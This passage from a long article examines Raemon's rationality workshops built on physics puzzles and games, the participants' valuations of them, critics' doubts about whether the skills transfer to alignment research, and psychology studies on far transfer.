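Raemon put the new average at about $1,100. The rise is encouraging, since enthusiasm for a workshop usually fades. But the answers had also become more spread out, and the average doesn't show that one person may have come away worse off. Partly because of cases like this, Raemon began advising people at risk of burnout not to come.

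The dollar figures are hard to interpret. The first person in the table thought the workshop's share of the credit for their new plan could be worth anything from $0 to $10,000, and said that $2,000 "felt about right". Nobody can know what that person would have done without the workshop. The participants had also chosen to come. Raemon presented the material confidently because people seemed to get more out of it if they expected it to work, which may be good teaching but probably also raised the ratings.

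At the second workshop the average valuation was $540, or $650 without one person who answered $0 and, in Raemon's view, had come for unusual reasons. Those averages imply that only about six people answered. The drop from $800 could easily be chance, because with six answers as scattered as those from the first workshop, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly $250 to $1,400.

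Figures like these can show that some people found the workshop well worth their time, but not that anyone's plans improved. They also helped Raemon work out who shouldn't attend. Raemon told prospective participants that the series didn't yet have a strong record and they shouldn't put much faith in the curriculum if it didn't make intuitive sense to them. Raemon also promised to give up if it wasn't obviously working in about a year.

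### The October weekend

By September 2024 Raemon was advertising more four-day "Cognitive Bootcamps", at $500 for the next and $1,000 for the one after. *Interested in Cognitive Bootcamp?*, the announcement, describes practice at solving confusing problems as now a secondary focus. Raemon still thought this practice was worth the time, but that it needed more follow-up practice to be useful. The ideal participants were teams who could choose their own projects, because they could develop the skills together and had the resources to act on a new plan.

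Raemon shortened one of the autumn workshops to two and a half days, from October 4 to 6. A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, attended and wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* within about three weeks. They thought the physics puzzles were a good exercise and useful for noticing what having an insight feels like, but liked "Baba Is You" best.

After playing three levels of the game and thinking about them at length, the research lead realised that they had run into trouble each time by ruling out possibilities too quickly once they felt fairly sure how the world worked. On one level they were convinced that only one solution was possible, and they found the right one almost as soon as it failed in the game. They wondered whether pretending that a favourite idea had already failed would have the same effect. Raemon hoped people would take this kind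 of lesson from puzzles, and the research lead learned it by comparing several attempts.

The research lead valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000, and guessed that it could be worth over $100,000 to someone in the right position who worked hard at applying it. They estimated that the techniques had already spared them days of work over the next few months, but this was a forecast, and they had been enthusiastic about deliberate practice before they came. They were less convinced by some of the material, such as the advice to always have three plans, two ways of seeing the problem and a crux. They most strongly recommended doing the exercises, which they considered much more useful than reading about them.

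For the next workshop, on October 25 to 27, Raemon planned to put up a whiteboard where people would write strategies that had helped them solve a problem. Anyone who then used a strategy successfully would add their initials, and the person whose strategies helped the most people would win a prize. Counting initials is a better measure than asking people how much they learned, because a strategy has to work for someone other than its inventor, but it only captures successes at the workshop, mostly on puzzles.

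### Skills for daily work

In a February 2025 comment under the original essay, Raemon reported that there had been six workshops of about four people each, and that the project had taken six or seven months of full-time work over about two years. Raemon was still collecting six-month follow-up answers from the second and third workshops, which seemed likely to get lower valuations than the first. Raemon hadn't really expected workshops of a few days to work that well, because it probably takes a couple of weeks to have a real chance of forming new habits.

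One possible solution was a month-long programme that would start with a workshop and continue with ordinary research, with frequent pauses to review how people were thinking. Raemon was undecided about it because it would probably take many attempts to get right, and there might not be time for that before AI became much more powerful.

By then Raemon had also changed the main aim of the training to making at least one new skill easy enough to use at work. People could then keep practising on the job, where the benefits would make up for the time spent, instead of finding spare hours for puzzles. Raemon therefore cut hour-long techniques down to five minutes or less, and encouraged people to answer a short list of questions about their goals and plans every morning. Doing this on easy days maintains the habit for the days when it matters. Regular use also gives Raemon something to measure,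 since it is fairly easy to find out whether someone still uses a skill, even if it is hard to say how much it helps.

In the autumn of 2024, Raemon set a personal goal of doubling Lightcone's productivity within a year, partly through these techniques and partly by automating work with language models. When a task took the team hours or days, Raemon would ask how to reduce it to five minutes of thought and an automated query. Raemon had also suggested that human "thinking assistants", who keep track of a researcher's goals and habits, could serve as prototypes for AI tools that do the same. One reader began building a start-up around AI-assisted practice, based heavily on Raemon's exercises.

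Raemon's priorities then moved toward public campaigning about AI. An undated note by Raemon describes the broad strategy for "last year and this year" as "waking up humanity", and in February 2026 Raemon was gathering pledges for a "Don't Build It" march. Raemon has also kept writing about thinking skills, publishing a post on finding cruxes that same month and one in April on trigger-action plans, which are specific rules for what to do in a particular situation.

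Raemon has also been working on a rationality training website with Screwtape, another LessWrong user. The site came up when Eplin asked, in *Anna Eplin's Shortform*, whether anyone had made a free app that teaches rationality the way Duolingo teaches languages. Raemon compared the planned site to Codewars, where programmers solve short coding challenges, and to an older version of the maths and science site Brilliant. Another commenter told Eplin that a bigger obstacle than the technology is that nobody really knows how to train people to correct for their biases in a way that improves their decisions in real life.

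## Does practice on physics puzzles carry over to research?

Nobody has tested whether practice on physics puzzles carries over to research. Raemon's critics mostly accept that people can get better at Epstein's puzzles, but doubt that this makes them better at anything as different as alignment research. The most closely related psychological studies give Raemon some support, but mostly for training that lasted much longer than his exercise or was more similar to the skill it was meant to improve.

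### Who chooses the question?

In a comment on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, the LessWrong user aysja argued that feedback loops suit engineering, where people know what they are aiming at and can check how close they are. In a young science, much of the difficulty is finding the right question. Epstein's puzzles give the solver the question and a short list of possible answers.

aysja's example was Darwin. When he boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists, that species had separate origins and never changed. He did use feedback on the voyage, for instance by predicting what rock formations he would find before he reached them. But aysja couldn't see what feedback would have led him to an idea he wasn't even considering. In another comment, aysja added that Darwin, once convinced that species change, needed about another year and a half to work out why. He realised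 within a few months that breeders change animals by selection, but took about a year more to see how nature could do the selecting. For most of that time he had no obvious progress to report.

aysja therefore thought that a taste for quick feedback could do harm. Researchers may have to stay confused for years, without being able to explain to colleagues or funders what they are doing. If they feel they need a clear target, they may replace the real problem with the nearest thing they can define or measure. The risk is considerable in alignment, where researchers still disagree about what basic terms like "agency" and "deception" mean.

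A second critic, apparently the "Adam" Raemon mentions in reply, suspected that practice with quick feedback mostly helps with other trivial problems, whose solutions someone already knows. The critic also offered the physicist Michael Faraday as a counterexample, because he had excellent feedback and an excellent sense of what to ask next. The critic hadn't worked out why Faraday's research seemed so much closer than physics puzzles to what alignment needs.

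Perhaps the difference is that Faraday chose his own questions. aysja describes Faraday's candle lectures as mostly noticing something odd, then asking what would happen if he changed it. By that standard, the solver in the "Expansion of Nothing" attempt was most like Faraday when they went beyond Epstein's question and asked about the two rods.

Raemon agreed that researchers shouldn't choose their work by how quickly it gives feedback. The essay was about how to train people for vague, early-stage science, and many people were already drifting toward work with quick feedback without any training. Raemon would be "extremely surprised" if aysja and Adam spent a day designing feedback loops for early science and found none that all three thought worth trying.

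Raemon hopes that habits people form on puzzles will carry over to their research. If they do, a preference for questions with printed answers could carry over too. Exercises that make people find the question themselves would reduce this risk.

Another commenter noticed that the puzzles in Epstein's book have no adversary, whereas an alignment method has to withstand a very capable system that may find and exploit its flaws. The commenter suggested tasks such as designing a set of trading cards with no game-breaking combinations, or entering a programming contest against highly refined opponents. Raemon liked the idea but thought that several of the suggestions would take too long to set up as exercises.

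### Is there a general skill to learn?

A commenter on *Rationality Research Report* doubted that much thinking skill exists apart from knowledge of a field. For example, when advised to break a skill into subskills and practise the most important ones, someone who knows the field can rule out most of the possibilities at once, while a newcomer just gets a long list. The commenter guessed that about 95% of what makes the method work is specific to the field, so improving the general part soon brings little benefit. They also thought that most discoverers were lucky to be interested in the right thing, and that many were badly wrong about other important questions. General principles might save people from gross errors without improving the work of the best researchers.

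Raemon accepted this picture of how science normally works, but didn't think normal science would solve the problems Raemon cared about soon enough. Raemon also thought that some habits help in many fields, such as asking what the goal is, what contributes most to it and what would show progress. Most senior researchers already know this but don't always think of it when it matters. For example, Raemon suspected that some put off the hardest and most uncertain part of a problem, although starting with it would show them sooner whether to give up. If the main weakness is forgetting familiar advice, the training only has to get people to use it more often. That is more plausible than a general improvement in thinking, but a good checklist might achieve it too.

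In the comments on the original essay, Raemon said that "weak transfer learning" between related technical fields would be enough to matter. A pianist who takes up another instrument already knows something about chords and musical structure. Another commenter recalled that martial arts instructors could pick out adult beginners who had done dance, yoga or gymnastics, but not those who had played football or run track. Presumably the first group had already learned skills such as balance. Any carryover from Epstein's puzzles to research would likewise depend on which subskills the two share.

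When Bird Concept and Raemon discussed transfer, Raemon's main candidate for a skill that might carry over was coping with overwhelm. The methods available depend on the setting. Someone at a desk can write everything down, while someone at a tense dinner can't take notes on who is angry with whom but might make a few marks on a napkin or leave the table for five minutes. Raemon expected people who practised in only one setting to learn a fairly narrow method, and thought they would need to practise in several settings and compare them. By that reasoning, two weeks of nothing but physics puzzles is a poor way to learn a general skill.

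Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander make a more hopeful argument in *Surfaces and Essences*, a book that a reader of *Rationality Research Report* brought up. Laboratory studies may find little transfer because the participants never understand the first problem deeply. People who know a subject well apply it widely, as economists do with supply and demand. But such familiarity usually takes years to develop, so the argument gives little reason to expect transfer from a short course.

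### Why not practise research directly?

A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* argued that someone who wants to be good at research should presumably practise research, just as someone who wants to be good at puzzle games should play puzzle games. They anticipated the reply that research gives too little feedback to practise on, and asked how anyone would then find out whether the puzzles had helped. They also couldn't think of anyone who became the best in a field by learning general skills first.

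Another reader answered that general skills are worth more to people who want to learn several fields. Raemon conceded that spending a month on machine learning or mathematical proofs instead could have more immediate benefits. Raemon made an exception for alignment because nobody is sure which specialist skills it needs, and general skills might help people choose.

There are other options besides physics puzzles and years of unguided research. One commenter suggested removing the titles, authors and dates from ten papers outside one's field and guessing how often other researchers have cited each. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the answers are available immediately and the task at least involves judging research. Raemon imagined a more ambitious version, in which experts from several fields would describe real situations and ask learners what to do or what would happen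 next. Learners would then compare their answers and principles with the experts'. Raemon thought this would take a very long time and might not work, but that parts of it were worth building for individual fields.

Even a small benefit would make the puzzles worthwhile. Raemon's 40 hours of practice are about 2% of a working year, so a lasting improvement of 2 or 3% would make up for that time in about a year. But practising something closer to research might help more in the same time, and nobody would notice a 2% improvement in their own work.

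### Learning how Epstein thinks

Solvers can also raise their scores by learning the puzzle writer's habits. Epstein's answers are often counterintuitive. Suppose each puzzle has three options and a solver's first guess is right on only one puzzle in five. If the solver always rejected that guess and picked one of the other two options at random, they would be right on two puzzles in five. This would double their score, even though they had learned nothing about physics and very little about thinking.

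Raemon accepted some of this, as the argument over "Not Far" showed, but worried more about a related danger, that someone who designs both the training and the tests may be "teaching to the test" without meaning to. Raemon therefore wanted other people to write questions in fields Raemon knew nothing about, and to check whether trained people beat untrained people of similar intelligence. That would be a good test because knowing Epstein's or Raemon's habits wouldn't help.

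### Are the right mindsets teachable?

In the comments on *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report*, Raemon explains why the colleague advised against a long course. The colleague thought that people either have the deep mindsets alignment research needs or they don't, and that even a great deal of teaching makes no difference.

Raemon disagreed, partly from the experience of learning to think more deliberately. Raemon also suspected that intelligence tests miss the relevant skills. The tests usually allow at most a couple of minutes per question, so they measure quick processing, which may be hard to improve. Problems that take an hour or more leave room for planning. Raemon guessed that a test of such problems, each from a different field, would measure a "slow intelligence" that depends partly on things people can learn, but thought that checking this would be very expensive.

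The colleague may be too pessimistic, but even a sympathetic LessWrong user could name only two acquaintances who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through deliberate practice. The user estimated that this takes a year or two of full-time work. If so, a weekend workshop could at most get someone started.

### What psychologists have found

Raemon commissioned another LessWrong user, niplav, to look for outside evidence. For the resulting review, *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), niplav spent about 20 hours on the subject, looking at 50 papers and reading ten. niplav concludes that far transfer is difficult but possible. Most of the review's effect sizes are given as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.35, the average person in the trained group scores higher than about 64% of the comparison group.

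In one of the larger trials, Herrnstein and colleagues (1986) studied 895 Venezuelan students with an average age of 13. Some took a course on decision-making four days a week for a year, while others took a different course. The trained students did better on three tests of general ability, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11. The smallest gain was on the Cattell test, which uses abstract patterns and depends less on schooling than most. The study shows that lessons in thinking can raise scores on tests that don't just repeat the lessons. But these students had a year of classes at around 13, while Raemon's participants are adults who mostly came for a few days.

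Fong and colleagues (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the idea that large samples are a better guide than small ones. Their 347 participants were adults and high-school students. Some only read a description, while others worked through examples of where the law does and doesn't apply. Practice with examples raised the odds of applying the law to new problems by a factor of about 2.7, which would take someone from a 50% chance to 73% and corresponds to a *d* of about 0.55. Similarly, someone solving Epstein's puzzles might learn to check which quantity a question is about and then do so elsewhere. But an instructor chose the rule for Fong's participants because it applies widely, whereas Epstein's readers have to find their own lessons and may choose badly.

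The training most like Raemon's exercise encourages people to make mistakes and think about them, with little other guidance. Keith and Frese (2008) combined studies of this method in which a total of 2,183 people learned to use software or to program. The comparison groups' training steered them away from errors. Encouraging errors worked better overall (*d* = 0.44), and the advantage was largest when people had to adapt what they had learned to new situations (*d* = 0.8). The advantage appeared only when people could clearly tell that they had made an error.

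This is good evidence for Raemon's decision to let people struggle with a puzzle before showing them a clear answer. It is much weaker evidence that the benefits reach research, even though niplav counts it as far transfer. Adapting a procedure from one software task to another involves much more similar problems than going from steam locomotives to AI alignment. The figures also compare two ways of training, so they don't show how much better either is than spending the time on something else.

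Evidence on teaching a general method of problem solving is poor. The mathematician George Pólya recommended understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. The last step is close to Raemon's review. niplav found three studies, all with Indonesian schoolchildren learning basic mathematics. One had 32 pupils, no random assignment and an effect size (*d*) of 0.71. Another, a randomised trial with 138 children, seemed to give a *d* of 2.4, which was so large that niplav suspected fraud or a calculation error. The third was written too confusingly to interpret.

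niplav found no study that settled whether calibration carries over from one subject to another. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that bridge players may judge their bids well, but that good calibration in one setting "transfers poorly, if at all, to another". niplav asked the Forecasting Research Institute and others for the research behind this claim and got only the bridge finding. But the best forecasters often beat specialists in the specialists' own subjects, so some people seem to have a general skill, though it may not come from training. Raemon was also unsure how far calibration transfers, which is a reason to practise it on one's own plans.

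niplav noted two reasons why these studies may be a poor guide. Two of the main ones date from 1986, when psychology had weaker standards of evidence, so the true effects may be smaller. Most participants were also students or military trainees with little reason to care, and Raemon's volunteers might gain more. Nobody knows which matters more. It would be surprising, though, if a few days of puzzles did more for general thinking than a year of lessons.

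### The experiment Raemon proposed

In 2023 Raemon sketched an experiment to test the idea on the kind of people and problems it was meant for. A large group would spend up to a few months on hard problems from several fields, chosen to be as different as possible. Each problem would have a clear answer and take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. Each person would get the problems in a random order. Participants would record predictions about whether their current approach would work, then review their thinking after each problem. A control group wouldn't take the full programme.

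The main test would be whether people do better on a problem when they meet it late in the programme. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the group gets a debugging problem in the first week, and the other half gets the same problem in the last. The two halves would be about equally able, so a difference in scores would have to come from what happened in between. An improvement would count as transfer only if the second half hadn't yet practised debugging, because otherwise they might simply have become better at it.

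People might do better later because they had got used to being tested, or because the weakest participants had dropped out. The control group could rule out these explanations if its members were given the same problems at the same times. Raemon would also need a group that did the problems without the reviews, to find out whether the reviews help or whether hours of hard problems are enough. The predictions would show whether people can learn which of their hunches to trust in an unfamiliar field, which is a large part of what Raemon means by research taste.

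Even a clear success would only show that skills transfer from some solvable problems to others. This would answer the critic who believes thinking skills barely transfer outside the field where people learned them, but not aysja, who is concerned with problems that nobody has formulated yet.

Raemon never ran the full experiment. In an update under *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Raemon explained that Lightcone wanted everyone to concentrate on LessWrong for a while, that nobody had come forward as a co-founder, and that the most suitable participants mostly couldn't commit full time. Recruiting enough participants would also have been difficult. With one score per person, a trial needs about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.35, and Raemon's first six workshops had about 24 participants in total. Scoring each person on many problems would reduce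 the number of people needed but take up much more of their time.

The puzzles could be useful as a test of thinking even if they don't train anyone. The idea came partly from a colleague, who in 2021 wanted alignment researchers to prove themselves in a field where mistakes are visible, such as physics or materials science. Bird Concept and Raemon record that Raemon wondered whether to train people's thinking or just check it. Someone who masters three very different kinds of problem is probably a good thinker, whatever the reason. But if a good puzzle solver turns out to be a good researcher, that isn't evidence of transfer, because the same ability could explain both.

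### Judging by one's own work

Raemon later acknowledged that there is no robust scientific evidence that this kind of practice improves thinking about open-ended questions. But Raemon thought people should try focused practice without waiting for such evidence, observe how it affects their own work, and change whatever isn't helping. Raemon asked skeptics whether careful practice with feedback was more likely to improve their thinking than only doing work where they rarely find out when they are wrong.

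That question is fair for someone who never practises, but it doesn't answer critics who would rather practise on something closer to research. Still, Raemon has a good reason to look at people's work, because a trial that used only puzzles could succeed without showing whether the practice helps with research, and an average result wouldn't show whether the exercise suits a particular person.

The effect of practice is hard to isolate because people's work changes for many other reasons. Screwtape pointed out that people keep getting better at things anyway, so any training can seem to work. A ten-year-old who knows some probability theory may beat one who doesn't at a card game, but both will lose to an experienced twenty-year-old. Raemon's own records have a similar limit. Raemon once gave only a 10% chance that, in some week six months later, Raemon would suggest to a Lightcone colleague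 that they make several plans and pick the best. It happened several times that week. The habit had clearly lasted, but the prediction didn't test whether it improved the colleagues' plans.

Random assignment could help here without a large trial. Someone could toss a coin before each suitable task to decide whether to use a technique, then have a colleague who doesn't know how the coin landed judge the work. This would suit a five-minute planning habit, which a person can use on one task and skip on the next. It wouldn't work for 40 hours of physics puzzles, because nobody can temporarily unlearn what they learned from them.
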